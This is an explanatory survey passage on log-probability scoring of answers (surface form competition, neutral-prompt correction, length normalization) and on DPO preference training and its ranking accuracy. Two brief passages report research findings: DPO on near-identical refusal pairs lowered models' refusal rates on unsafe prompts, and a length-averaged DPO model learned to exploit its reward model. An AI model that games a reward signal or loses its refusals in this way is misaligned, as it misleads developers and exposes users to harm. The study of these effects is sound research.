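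Gu and colleagues tested one open model throughout its training on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects used here only for evaluation. Until the model had seen about 400 billion tokens, its letter answers were no better than chance, but ranking the answer texts by probability already gave a useful signal. Later in training, letters worked better. Llama 3 70B, a strong open model from 2024, scored 93.7% on the school science test ARC-Challenge when it chose letters, but 69.0% when the researchers ranked the answer texts. Picking the most probable text can therefore greatly understate what a capable model knows.

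### Surface form competition

Different ways of expressing the same idea share its probability. If the right answer is a computer, "computer" and "PC" each get part of it. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this problem after the surface forms, or exact strings, that compete for probability.

The main example in "Surface Form Competition" (Holtzman et al., 2021) asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The options are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". Only the whirlpool bath makes sense, but a model would more naturally write "bathtub", which isn't on the list. Suppose it gives "bathtub" a probability of 0.60, "whirlpool bath" 0.03 and "puddle" 0.05. The two baths together are more than twelve times as probable as the puddle, but the test records "puddle" as the model's answer because it doesn't count "bathtub".

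Small changes in wording can greatly change a completion's score. Holtzman and colleagues used GPT-3 to score two completions of "The bar closed because". The log-probability was about −16 for "it was 3 AM" and about −20 for "it was 3:30AM". The first is therefore about 55 times as probable, although the two reasons mean nearly the same thing.

### Subtracting the score after a neutral prompt

The proposed remedy is to measure how probable each answer is without the question and subtract that. For a question $x$, an answer $y$ and a neutral prompt $n$ such as "the answer is:", the corrected score is

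$$c(y) = \log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y \mid n).$$

This is a form of pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more probable one thing becomes given another. If a phrase is rare everywhere, both probabilities are low and its rarity cancels out.

Suppose that answers X and Y have these scores:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability after the question | −6 | −5 |
| Log-probability after the neutral prompt | −9 | −6 |
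| Corrected score | +3 | +1 |

Y has the higher raw score, but X has the higher corrected score, because the question makes X about 20 times as probable as it was after the neutral prompt and Y only about 2.7 times as probable. A corrected score can be positive, so it is not a log-probability.

Bayes' rule shows why this could remove the competition. Ignoring the neutral prompt's wording,

$$\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y)} = \frac{P(x \mid y)}{P(x)}.$$

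The question's probability, $P(x)$, is the same for every option, so ranking answers by the left-hand side is the same as ranking them by how probable each one makes the question. This second ranking scores the same string for every option, so an answer doesn't lose probability to its synonyms.

Holtzman and colleagues compared the scoring rules on 16 test sets, using GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Depending on the model, the corrected score was best or tied for best on 62.5% to 87% of the test sets. The table gives some accuracies for the largest GPT-3 when the prompt contained no solved examples.

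| Test | Sum | Mean per token | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 40.2% | 43.2% | 45.5% |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

The correction does worse on HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, for different reasons. Many wrong endings in HellaSwag would be odd after any passage, so an ending's probability without context is evidence about whether it is right. The correction removes that evidence. In ARC-Easy, many right answers are stock phrases, which the correction penalizes for being common.

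Holtzman and colleagues also tried to remove the competition directly by swapping the two halves of each item in COPA, a cause-and-effect test. They scored "the bar closed" after each possible reason, "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM", instead of scoring the reasons themselves. Their results only partly support their conclusion that competition was the main cause of the raw score's weakness. With the halves swapped, raw scoring did better on four of the eight models, worse on three and the same on one. The largest model fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. The swapped sentences are less natural, which may have offset some of the benefit, but the correction evidently does something besides undoing competition.

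### What a neutral prompt takes away

Some answers are probable after the neutral prompt because they are often true, but the correction treats that probability as an effect of wording alone. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that different questions now "compete for each answer choice", so an answer that fits many questions gets an artificially low corrected score.

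The corrected scores also depend on the choice of neutral prompt. If another neutral prompt gave X −7 and Y −6.5 in the example above, the corrected scores would be +1 and +1.5, and Y would again score higher. Holtzman and colleagues found that estimates of an answer's probability with no context varied widely, so they used a short phrase suited to each task, such as "because" for causes. The correction didn't make results stable across question prompts. On film reviews, the largest GPT-3 averaged 74.8% over 15 prompts with the correction and 72.5% without it, and the standard deviation was at least 14 points in both cases.

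Researchers disagree on whether the neutral prompt should list the options. In *Consistency Without Alignment*, Huynh (2026) had models pick a clue from a fixed menu to convey a hidden pair of objects. Huynh first used a neutral prompt without the menu but rejected it, because a model's leaning towards particular options exists only when the menu is in the prompt and changes with the number of options. Wiegreffe and colleagues had tried both versions on ordinary tests, and including the options gave lower accuracy. Huynh's argument for the design is sound, but listing the options evidently doesn't guarantee better answers.

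Contextual calibration applies the same idea to tasks with fixed labels. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave GPT-3 one negative and one positive film review with their labels, followed by "N/A" in place of a third review. An unbiased model would give each label 50%, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. To correct for this, the method divides each label's probability by the probability that label receives with the empty input. For a review scored 60% Positive and 40% Negative, this gives 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for Positive and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for Negative, so the answer changes to Negative. In practice, Zhao and colleagues average the results from three empty inputs. The method raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. "Calibration" here means correcting for the model's bias toward certain labels, not making its stated probabilities match real frequencies.

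Even "N/A" favours one answer in some tasks. In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) studied a task in which the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. When the question and the sentence were both "N/A", the model leaned towards yes, apparently because the two texts matched. They instead average the model's probabilities over a batch of real test items and subtract the average. This avoids artificial inputs, but if most of the batch deserves a yes, the subtraction removes part of a correct judgement.

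### How much competition is there?

Higher accuracy after a correction doesn't prove that competition was to blame, so Wiegreffe and colleagues looked for a way to limit how large it could be. Synonyms of the options can hold no more probability than the options themselves leave over. If $M$ is the candidate mass, the total probability of the listed options, competition is at most $1 - M$. It cannot have changed the model's choice if

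$$1 - M < p_1 - p_2,$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the two leading options. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. The remaining 0.10 could lift the idea of a puddle to 0.45 at most, which is still too little.

When the inequality fails, competition may or may not have affected the choice. The inequality nearly always fails for full-sentence answers, because the model assigns them so little of the probability.

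The simplest way to raise the candidate mass is to list the options in the prompt. A model that has seen "whirlpool bath" on the list is more likely to write that instead of "bathtub". A solved example also helps, since it shows that the reply should repeat an option or its letter. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models, all now old, on MMLU and two other tests. The table compares scores on 1,140 MMLU questions with and without lettered options in the prompt. Both prompts include one solved example, and guessing would score 25%.

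| Model | Candidate mass, question only | Candidate mass, lettered options | Accuracy, question only | Accuracy, lettered options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B (base) | 2.5% | 97.9% | 33.9% | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 curie (base) | 2.6% | 98.5% | 34.2% | 26.4% |
| GPT-3 davinci (base) | 4.4% | 98.7% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
| FLAN-T5 XXL (instruction-tuned) | 3.4% | 99.4% | 34.2% | 54.3% |
| text-davinci-003 (instruction-tuned) | 4.9% | 99.9% | 47.5% | 65.3% |

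Listing the options nearly eliminated the room for competition in every model, but accuracy fell almost to chance in two of the base models. Raising the total probability of the options doesn't ensure that the right one scores highest. When Wiegreffe and colleagues varied the parts of the prompt separately, the list of options accounted for most of the probability mass. Adding the question raised that mass by only about 3 percentage points but raised accuracy by 12. The weaker base models did best with the bare question, probably because it most resembles the text they had learned to predict. The instruction-tuned models could use the list.

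The neutral-prompt correction followed the opposite pattern. It always helped when the prompt omitted the options, and raised OPT's accuracy on OpenBookQA from 27.8% to 51.0% with one solved example. With lettered options, it cut FLAN-T5's MMLU accuracy from 54.3% to 38.3%. Wiegreffe and colleagues recommend omitting the options and applying the correction for base models, and including the options without the correction for instruction-tuned ones. This is sensible advice for tests with an answer key, but it means that comparing two models can require a different procedure for each.

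### Tokens, characters and bytes

Other rules deal with length. The sum and the mean have the length biases described earlier, and the mean also depends on the tokenizer, which differs between model families. Suppose two models assign the same total log-probability to each of two answers, but the second model's tokenizer splits answer P into more tokens. P's mean log-probability is then higher under the second model.

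| | Answer P | Answer Q |
|---|---|---|
| Summed log-probability, both models | −6.0 | −5.2 |
| Mean, first model | −1.5 (4 tokens) | −1.3 (4 tokens) |
| Mean, second model | −1.0 (6 tokens) | −1.3 (4 tokens) |
| Log-probability per character, both models | −0.20 (30 characters) | −0.26 (20 characters) |

The per-token mean is higher for Q under the first model and for P under the second, although each text has the same probability under both models. Dividing by characters gives the same result for both models because a text's character count doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Dividing by bytes, the units in which computers store text, has the same advantage. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), an Italian benchmark, notes that the two are nearly the same for English, where most characters take one byte. Characters in many other alphabets take two or more.

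*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) and *TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for tokenizers, both divide by the number of bytes when comparing models with different tokenizers. *TokEval* adds that the bytes should be counted in the original text, since encoding and decoding can change its length. Dividing by bytes gives the models' probabilities a common unit, but doesn't make them comparable in every other way. Huynh never compares raw log-probabilities across model families, only the choices they lead to.

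Dividing log-probability by character count also favors the longer of two equally likely answers. If "yes" and "no" each have a probability of one half, and the count includes the space before each word, "yes" scores higher (−0.17 per character against −0.23 for "no") because it has one more letter. Gu and colleagues therefore don't divide by length for yes-or-no questions.

It is not entirely clear why dividing by length helps. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that it may partly approximate their own correction. Tokenizers tend to produce tokens of roughly equal frequency, so an answer with more tokens is usually less probable without the question. The token count would then be a crude estimate of that probability, which their correction measures with a neutral prompt.

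### The rules in current use

Gu and colleagues tested 15 base models on ten tests and compared four ways to score an answer. They used its log-probability uncorrected, divided it by the number of tokens, divided it by the number of characters, or subtracted the log-probability of the same answer after the neutral prompt "Answer:". Dividing by characters worked best for all 15 models on HellaSwag, and subtracting the neutral-prompt score worked best for all 15 on OpenBookQA, so their standard assigns a rule to each test. It subtracts the neutral-prompt score for OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge, whose answers tend to contain unusual phrases, and divides by characters for most of the others.

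Recent work still follows several conventions. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) applies the OLMES assignments, but uses the raw sum on a grammar test that the standard doesn't cover. The LM Evaluation Harness, a common program for running such tests, reports accuracy both from the raw sum and after dividing that sum by the answer's length in bytes, according to *Evalita-LLM*. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) uses the same program with length-normalized scores for open models, but has closed models write their answers because their probabilities aren't available. In *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026), a study of very small models, the better divisor varied with the training method. Dividing by characters often worked better than dividing by tokens on HellaSwag and another test, PIQA, but models trained to produce answer labels often did better with tokens.

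Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent comparison of scoring methods in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, testing 26 models with 2 billion parameters each on 80 tasks in four languages. They judged each method by whether its results rose steadily during training, were clearly distinguishable from chance, and ranked the models consistently from one checkpoint to the next. Dividing the log-probability by the number of characters did best overall, but won only 55% of its comparisons. The neutral-prompt correction was the best method for distinguishing small models' results from chance and the worst for showing steady improvement. On three larger models, its win rate for separation from chance fell from 66% to 17%.

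Qian and colleagues also show that two reasonable-looking procedures can rank the same six Norwegian models in nearly opposite orders, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of −0.6. With no ties, that means the procedures disagreed on the order of 12 of the 15 possible pairs of models. But the procedures differed in several ways, including whether the model chose a letter or the researchers ranked answer texts, so the length rule alone can't explain the disagreement.

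Huynh's experiment changes only the scoring rule. The neutral-prompt correction, the sum and the mean often picked different menu options, with agreement rates of only 58.0% and 63.4%. Huynh then measured how well each of seven models' choices singled out the hidden objects, on a scale where random choice scores 0.459. With the correction, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.472, ranking sixth and indistinguishable from random choice. With the sum, it scored 0.598 and tied for second. Qwen3-8B came first under every rule. This suggests that a large difference between models can persist when the rule changes, but a model's middling rank may result from the choice of rule.

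### When there is no right answer

Gu and colleagues could choose a rule for each test partly because they knew which one gave the highest accuracy. Nobody can choose by accuracy for questions about animal welfare or politics, and a researcher who picks the rule that produces the most plausible preferences has assumed the result. It is better to do as Huynh does and fix the main rule in advance, report every finding under the other rules as well, and state when a finding depends on a particular rule.

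The neutral-prompt correction also changes what a preference score measures. Suppose a model tends to take the animals' side even after a bare "Answer:". Some of that tendency may come from common phrases and some from a real leaning, and the subtraction removes both. The corrected score measures how far the particular question moves the model towards one answer, not the model's overall leaning. This may be useful for comparing fine-tunes, because training that makes moral verdicts more probable after every prompt would raise both terms, and the increases would largely cancel, but so would a real change of outlook that appeared after every prompt.

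Listing both positions in the prompt reduces competition, but the letters and order of the options then affect the scores. The alternative closest to scoring answers directly is to write several paraphrases of each position. Wiegreffe and colleagues note that a complete list of the strings that express an answer is rarely available, so the researcher scores a sample and has to decide how to combine the results.

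Suppose two paraphrases of one position score −16 and −20, while both paraphrases of the rival position score −17. Adding the probabilities and taking the logarithm gives −15.98 for the first position and −16.31 for the second, so the first wins. Averaging the log-probabilities gives −18 and −17, so the second wins. Adding estimates how often the model would write any of the listed sentences, and the total depends mostly on the likeliest one. It suits a claim about what a model is likely to write. Averaging gives each wording the same weight, which suits a claim that a preference holds across wordings, although a single awkward sentence can lower a position's score considerably. With either method, both positions should have the same number of paraphrases, written with equal care, because each additional sentence can only increase a sum of probabilities.

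Reporting the individual comparisons also helps. Five paraphrases on each side make 25 pairs, and a preference that appears in 24 of them is much less likely to come from the wording of a single paraphrase than one that appears in 14. The pairs are not independent, since each sentence occurs in five of them. They can also all share a bias, such as the difference in syntax between the two sides of the animal-welfare pairs.

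Agreement across wordings also doesn't show that a model is responding to the right thing, as Huynh's experiment illustrates. Huynh scored seven models under three rules, and in all 21 combinations the model's choices depended reliably on which objects it had to describe. In eight combinations, though, the choices singled out those objects no better than random choices would, within the experiment's precision. The models in those eight were responding consistently to the wrong thing, which Huynh could tell only because the task had a reference answer computed without the models.

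## Chat models trained on human preferences: length and the starting model

Developers turn base models into chat models partly by training them on pairs of answers to the same prompt, labelled to show which one people preferred. These pairs can be used to test log-probability scoring because, unlike with questions about animal welfare, we know which preference the training was meant to instil. If a higher score means that a model prefers an answer, a chat model should usually score the chosen answer higher. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) tested this prediction on the open chat models of the time. The prediction barely held under one of the two scoring methods and failed under the other.

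### How DPO uses log-probabilities

The older method of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model to give higher scores to the answers people prefer. They then train the chat model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting from the reference model, a copy of the chat model from before this training. A constant $\beta$ scales the penalty.

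Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. For any reward $r$, the best policy under the penalty is the reference model with each answer's probability reweighted by its reward. In terms of log-probabilities,

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x).$$

Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

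$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The remaining term is the implicit reward, $\beta$ times the amount by which training raised the answer's log-probability.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on this quantity. Let $m$ be the chat model's margin in favour of the preferred answer, computed from sums, and let $m_{\text{ref}}$ be the reference model's margin on the same pair. DPO minimizes

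$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m - m_{\text{ref}})\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

When training starts, $m$ equals $m_{\text{ref}}$ and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69, on every pair. The loss falls as $m$ rises above $m_{\text{ref}}$. It has no threshold at $m = 0$, where the preferred answer becomes more probable than the rejected one.

### Ranking accuracy before and after training

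Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 random examples from each of six preference datasets, whose labels came from crowdworkers, votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, and GPT-4, among other sources. They scored the answers with more than a dozen open models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 and Gemma. Ranking accuracy was mostly below 60%. The exception was a synthetic dataset on which most models exceeded 90% by mean log-probability, but base models did about as well there as chat models, so preference training doesn't explain the high accuracy.

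The most informative dataset was AlpacaFarm's validation set, which has votes from several people on each pair. Four preference-tuned models ranked 40% to 42% of its pairs correctly by sum and 53% to 54% by mean. The paper's detailed results also cover earlier versions of the same models:

| Model and training method | Sum, before | Sum, after | Mean, before | Mean, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 7B (DPO) | 41.9% | 42.1% | 53.2% | 53.4% |
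| Zephyr 7B (DPO) | 41.5% | 42.1% | 54.5% | 54.3% |
| Llama 2 7B (RLHF) | 42.1% | 40.2% | 53.0% | 53.4% |
| Gemma 7B (RLHF) | 40.4% | 39.1% | 53.6% | 55.6% |

For Llama 2 and Gemma, "before" means the base model, because the actual reference models were not tested. The paper's summary table gives 40% and 54% for the tuned Gemma, which match the base model's figures and differ slightly from the tuned model's detailed figures. Neither detail matters much, since no model changed by more than two points.

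Zephyr did little better on UltraFeedback, another of the six datasets, even though its developers had trained it on that dataset. UltraFeedback has four answers per prompt, and Chen and colleagues counted a ranking as correct only if all four were in the right order, which happens by chance one time in 24 (4.2%). Zephyr's mean log-probabilities gave the right order for 2.7% of prompts before DPO and 3.5% after.

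### Why the sum falls below one half

A score of 42% is worse than guessing, and length explains most of it. People usually choose the longer answer, and the sum penalizes every additional token. Suppose that a chat model scores a preferred answer of 120 tokens and a rejected one of 80 tokens:

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 120 | 80 | |
| Summed log-probability | −108 | −80 | −28 |
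| Mean log-probability | −0.90 | −1.00 | +0.10 |

The preferred answer has a higher mean log-probability per token, but its summed log-probability is 28 nats lower. To score higher on the sum, it would need a mean of at least −0.67 nats per token.

If annotators chose the longer answer in 60% of pairs, a rule that always picked the shorter one would score 40%. Choosing answers by summed log-probability gave similar results. On AlpacaFarm, every model tested scored between 39% and 42%, and GPT-2, which is far weaker than the others, got the same 40.2% as Llama 2's chat version. On the Reddit test pairs, every model scored between 23% and 25%. Models that differ so much in ability would be unlikely to agree this closely if the sum measured answer quality.

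The mean removes most of this handicap, but Chen and colleagues doubt that the result has much practical meaning, because it is unclear how anyone would sample from a length-normalized likelihood. *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment* (Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, 2024) defines a length-normalized distribution by taking the geometric mean of each text's token probabilities and dividing it by the sum of these means over all possible texts. But nobody can compute that sum, and it is finite only if texts have a maximum length.

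Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) argue in *SimPO* that the mean log-probability per token matches how models generate text better than the sum does. They note that beam search, which builds several candidate answers at once and keeps the best, commonly ranks candidates by their mean. This is a reasonable argument for systems that use beam search, but a chatbot that draws one token at a time produces texts with the frequencies given by the sum.

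### The odds a model inherits

Even perfect training would leave some pairs in the wrong order. Let $a$ be the share of raters who prefer the answer $y^+$ to its rival $y^-$. Chen and colleagues assume that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of choosing one answer over another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards. Perfect training then makes $\sigma(\beta(m - m_{\text{ref}}))$ equal to $a$. Undoing the $\sigma$ shows that training multiplies the reference model's odds, $\exp(m_{\text{ref}})$, by $(a/(1-a))^{1/\beta}$. In logarithms, it adds a fixed amount to the starting margin:

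$$m^* = m_{\text{ref}} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{a}{1-a}$$

The same result holds for perfect RLHF.

Suppose that the reference model's margin is −10 nats, that 70% of raters choose the preferred answer, and that $\beta$ is 0.1. Training adds log(0.7/0.3)/0.1, or about 8.5 nats, which raises the margin to −1.5. The rejected answer was about 22,000 times as probable as the preferred one before training and is 4.6 times as probable afterward. Training has worked as designed, but the pair still counts as a failure in ranking accuracy. A starting gap of 10 nats is not unusual, since it amounts to 0.1 nats per token between two answers of 100 tokens each.

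With these settings, more than 73% of raters would have to prefer the answer for perfect training to put it ahead. A smaller penalty would also put it ahead, since $\beta = 0.01$ would add 85 nats instead of 8.5. Most datasets record only one vote per pair, which makes $a$ appear to be 100% and the ideal margin infinite. The actual margin then depends on when the developers stop training.

Chen and colleagues used the formula to estimate the ranking accuracy that perfect training would achieve on AlpacaFarm, trying five values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10. With summed log-probabilities, the median estimate was 93% for Gemma and 99% for the other three models, far above the 40% to 42% they observed. Some of these estimates look too high. At $\beta = 10$, even a unanimous vote adds only about 0.7 nats under the paper's settings, but the lowest estimate for Zephyr is still 90%. Its starting model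 ranked about 42% of the pairs correctly, so to reach 90%, nearly half of all pairs would need a starting gap of less than 0.7 nats, which is unlikely unless the answers are very short. The similarity between the models before and after training doesn't depend on these estimates.

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on conversations rated by crowdworkers. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, the loss fell steadily, but when the model did best on new data, fewer than 10% of the training pairs it had initially ranked in the wrong order had switched. Most of the improvement came from widening margins that were already positive.

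This follows from the loss function. If the preferred answer's log-probability starts $c$ nats below the rejected answer's, the two become equal only when the loss on that pair falls to $\log(1 + e^{-\beta c})$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the loss must fall from 0.69 to 0.31 to close a deficit of 10 nats, and to 0.007 to close a deficit of 50. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO weights each pair's gradient by $\sigma(-\beta(m - m_{\text{ref}}))$, which shrinks as the deficit closes. The weight starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.27 by the time a deficit of 10 nats has closed, or to 0.007 for a deficit of 50.

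### Subtracting the starting model

In the example with a starting margin of −10, the chat model's margin was about −1.5. Subtracting the reference model's margin leaves 8.5 nats, and multiplying by $\beta$ gives 0.85. $\sigma(0.85)$ is 0.7, the share of raters who preferred the answer. The subtraction recovers the trained preference exactly, although the raw margin has the opposite sign.

The raw margin shows which of two texts the chat model is more likely to write, so it is the one to use for predicting what users will see. The difference between the margins shows which text the preference training favoured. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, call the share of pairs for which this difference has the right sign *contextual preference accuracy*. They show that DPO's loss controls this share, but stress that the preferred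 answer can still be the less probable one when the sign is right.

Subtraction also corrects for the penalty on long answers, much as the neutral-prompt correction does for rare phrases. If the reference model gave the 120-token answer a log-probability of −114 and the 80-token answer −81, its margin would be −33, compared with the chat model's −28. Subtracting the reference model's margin from the chat model's gives +5, because the extra 40 tokens lower the log-probability by about the same amount under both models.

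In practice, subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities helps, but it has to be the right reference model. *RewardBench* (2024) scored ten DPO models with and without their reference models, and the results were clearly worse without them. It also notes that some developers don't document which reference model they used. A researcher who uses the wrong one measures the effect of every difference between the two models, which may include much more than preference training.

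The recovered preference may not extend far beyond the training data. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) tested DPO's implicit reward in five settings unlike its training data. Its accuracy dropped by 3% on average and 7% at most, and they conclude that it generalizes less well than a separately trained reward model. The gap was wider in *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, where the DPO version of Tulu 3 8B picked the right answer in 55.4% of pairs after subtraction, compared with 70.0% for a leading reward model of similar size.

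People tend to choose longer answers, so a model trained on their preferences can learn to favour length itself. Subtraction can't remove a bias that comes from this training. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, found this kind of bias in reward models. They had GPT-4o prepare correct and incorrect answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. When the incorrect answer had the more elaborate style, even state-of-the-art reward models averaged only 46.6% accuracy. Their remedy is to compare answers written in the same style, which would suit log-probability scoring too.

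Any single score per answer has one more limitation. For three answers to the same prompt, the margins must cancel around the triangle:

$$m(A,B) + m(B,C) + m(C,A) = 0$$

If 60% of people prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the Bradley–Terry model requires 78% to prefer A to C, but people's choices need not obey this rule. Wills and colleagues prove that when real preferences break the rule, a larger model cannot remove the resulting error. Log-probability margins between fixed answers to one prompt are also differences between single scores, so they can never form a cycle. Perfect transitivity in a model's scored preferences therefore follows from the subtraction and is not evidence that the model's preferences are consistent.

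### A wider margin and a less probable answer

The margin can grow while both answers lose probability. If the preferred answer falls from −100 to −110 nats and the rejected one from −100 to −130, the margin rises from 0 to 20, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.13. But the model is now about 22,000 times less likely to write the preferred answer. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment* and investigate where the lost probability goes.

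They began with the simplest case, a single prompt with one-token answers. The prompt gave a statement and asked whether the model agreed. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and some of the lost probability went to "Yes". When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to variants such as lower-case "yes". The change in Llama is harmless because the meaning stays the same, but OLMo's training made the opposite of the intended answer more likely.

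Displacement tends to be worse when the two answers are similar. "No" and "Never" share most of their meaning, and the model represents them similarly, so lowering the probability of one also lowers the probability of the other. Training reinforces the direction in which the two tokens differ, and that direction may point towards something unrelated to either.

This affects safety training. Razin and colleagues had two chat models answer unsafe prompts, labelled refusals as preferable, and trained the models on the resulting pairs. For more than 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals, so on those prompts the models were learning to prefer one refusal to another. On the training prompts, Llama 3 8B's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma 2B's from 80.5% to 54.8%. A researcher looking only at the margins would have concluded that training was going well. Training on only the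 5% of pairs whose answers were least alike raised the refusal rates instead.

Close matching makes a pair good for measurement but risky to use for preference training.

Developers often try to prevent displacement by adding a term to the loss that rewards the model for giving the preferred answer a higher probability. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, this stopped the fall in refusals but worked less well than choosing pairs with more distinct answers. Another method, DPOP, penalizes the model when the preferred answer loses probability, but *Rethinking DPO* (2025) finds that it has shortcomings similar to DPO's.

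Ordinary DPO can still make the chosen answer less likely in somewhat newer models. *BPO* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by changing the loss to balance the treatment of the chosen and rejected answers. On mathematical reasoning, accuracy rose from 18.8% with DPO to 28.9% with BPO for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 35.0% to 46.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

### Ranking accuracy and win rate

Developers usually judge a chat model by its win rate, which is how often people or a judge model prefer the answers it writes to another model's, and seldom by how it ranks fixed answers. Chen and colleagues tracked both measures while training Pythia 2.8B with DPO. They measured win rate with a GPT-4 judge on 500 responses. Early in training, while the model was still close to its reference model, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising.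 The loss on held-out pairs was still falling at that point, so the drop in win rate was not overfitting in the usual sense.

Chen and colleagues also trained versions of the model with a weaker or stronger influence from the reference model. The two measures moved together when the influence was strong and diverged when it was weak. They suspect that increasing the margins too much damages the writing ability the model gained before preference training.

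Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-Optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar pattern in models of 7 and 35 billion parameters. They trained the models with DPO and two related methods, then used a reward model to compare the models' answers on 433 prompts with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and other systems. Neither making the preferred answer more probable nor widening its margin over the rejected answer reliably improved the results. The best models were often in the middle of the range on both measures, and under DPO very wide margins were associated with worse answers after about 1,000 training steps.

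They attribute this to variety in the models' answers. Models that gave the preferred answers higher probability recalled facts better, while models that gave them slightly lower probability wrote more varied answers and did better on open-ended prompts. Past a certain point, the lost probability went to irrelevant or nonsensical tokens. Scoring a fixed pair of answers doesn't show whether the lost probability went to useful alternatives or to nonsense, because both are outside the pair.

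In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) set two conditions for evaluating a model with preference data. If the model always gives the same answer, its score should increase with the chance that people prefer that answer. If it gives several answers, each should count in proportion to how often the model gives it. They prove that only win rate and close variants of it satisfy both conditions. Ranking accuracy fails the second because it gives a pair full weight even if the model would almost never write either answer.

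The conclusion depends on accepting the second condition, which suits questions about the quality of a model's output better than questions about its stance. A researcher who compares two fine-tunes on the same items to see whether some training data shifted a model's position isn't asking how good the answers are. But the second condition applies again if the researcher claims that users will notice the shift.

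### Training on the mean

Since DPO trains on sums, a researcher who scores a DPO model by the mean is measuring something its developers never directly trained. Meng and colleagues found that only about half of DPO's own training pairs ended up in the right order by mean log-probability. Their method, SimPO, trains on the mean itself. It drops the reference model and asks the preferred answer to win by at least a fixed amount $\gamma$:

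$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\, s_{\text{mean}}(y^+) - \beta\, s_{\text{mean}}(y^-) - \gamma\right)$$

Several other methods differ from DPO in the same two respects.

| Method | Score in the preference comparison | Uses a reference model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Sum | Yes |
| R-DPO | Sum, with a term for length | Yes |
| Length-averaged DPO | Mean | Yes |
| SLiC-HF, CPO | Sum | No |
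| RRHF, SimPO | Mean | No |
| ORPO | Odds based on the geometric mean | No |

In Meng and colleagues' tests on AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for answer length, Mistral 7B won 21.5% of comparisons after SimPO and 15.1% after DPO when both started from a base model with basic instruction training. Without SimPO's division by length, training led to longer but worse answers. SimPO's advantage over DPO may depend on tuning. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that DPO outperforms ORPO when the penalty is well chosen, reversing an earlier result.

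Grinsztajn and colleagues kept the reference model and divided each answer's log-probability ratio by its length. They trained Llama 2 7B to summarize Reddit posts and used a reward model to grade the summaries. For most of training, the model trained with averaging earned higher rewards than the ordinary version at the same length. It also learned to exploit the reward model more, and late in training some of its summaries ended in an endless string of punctuation. Averaging raised the best value of $\beta$ from 0.1 to 3, as one would expect when the margins are per token.

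These differences matter when comparing chat models from different developers. A mean margin is closer to the quantity SimPO optimizes than to the one DPO optimizes, so a SimPO model can appear to hold stronger preferences than a DPO model even if both learned from the same pairs.

### Do newer models behave differently?

More recent models can rank pairs much better than Chen and colleagues' results suggest. The largest Qwen2.5 models in Li's tests ranked about three quarters of the RewardBench pairs correctly, though instruction tuning again accounted for only a few percentage points of that. RewardBench's pairs differ from AlpacaFarm's, and the higher accuracy may be due as much to clearer differences between the answers as to better models.

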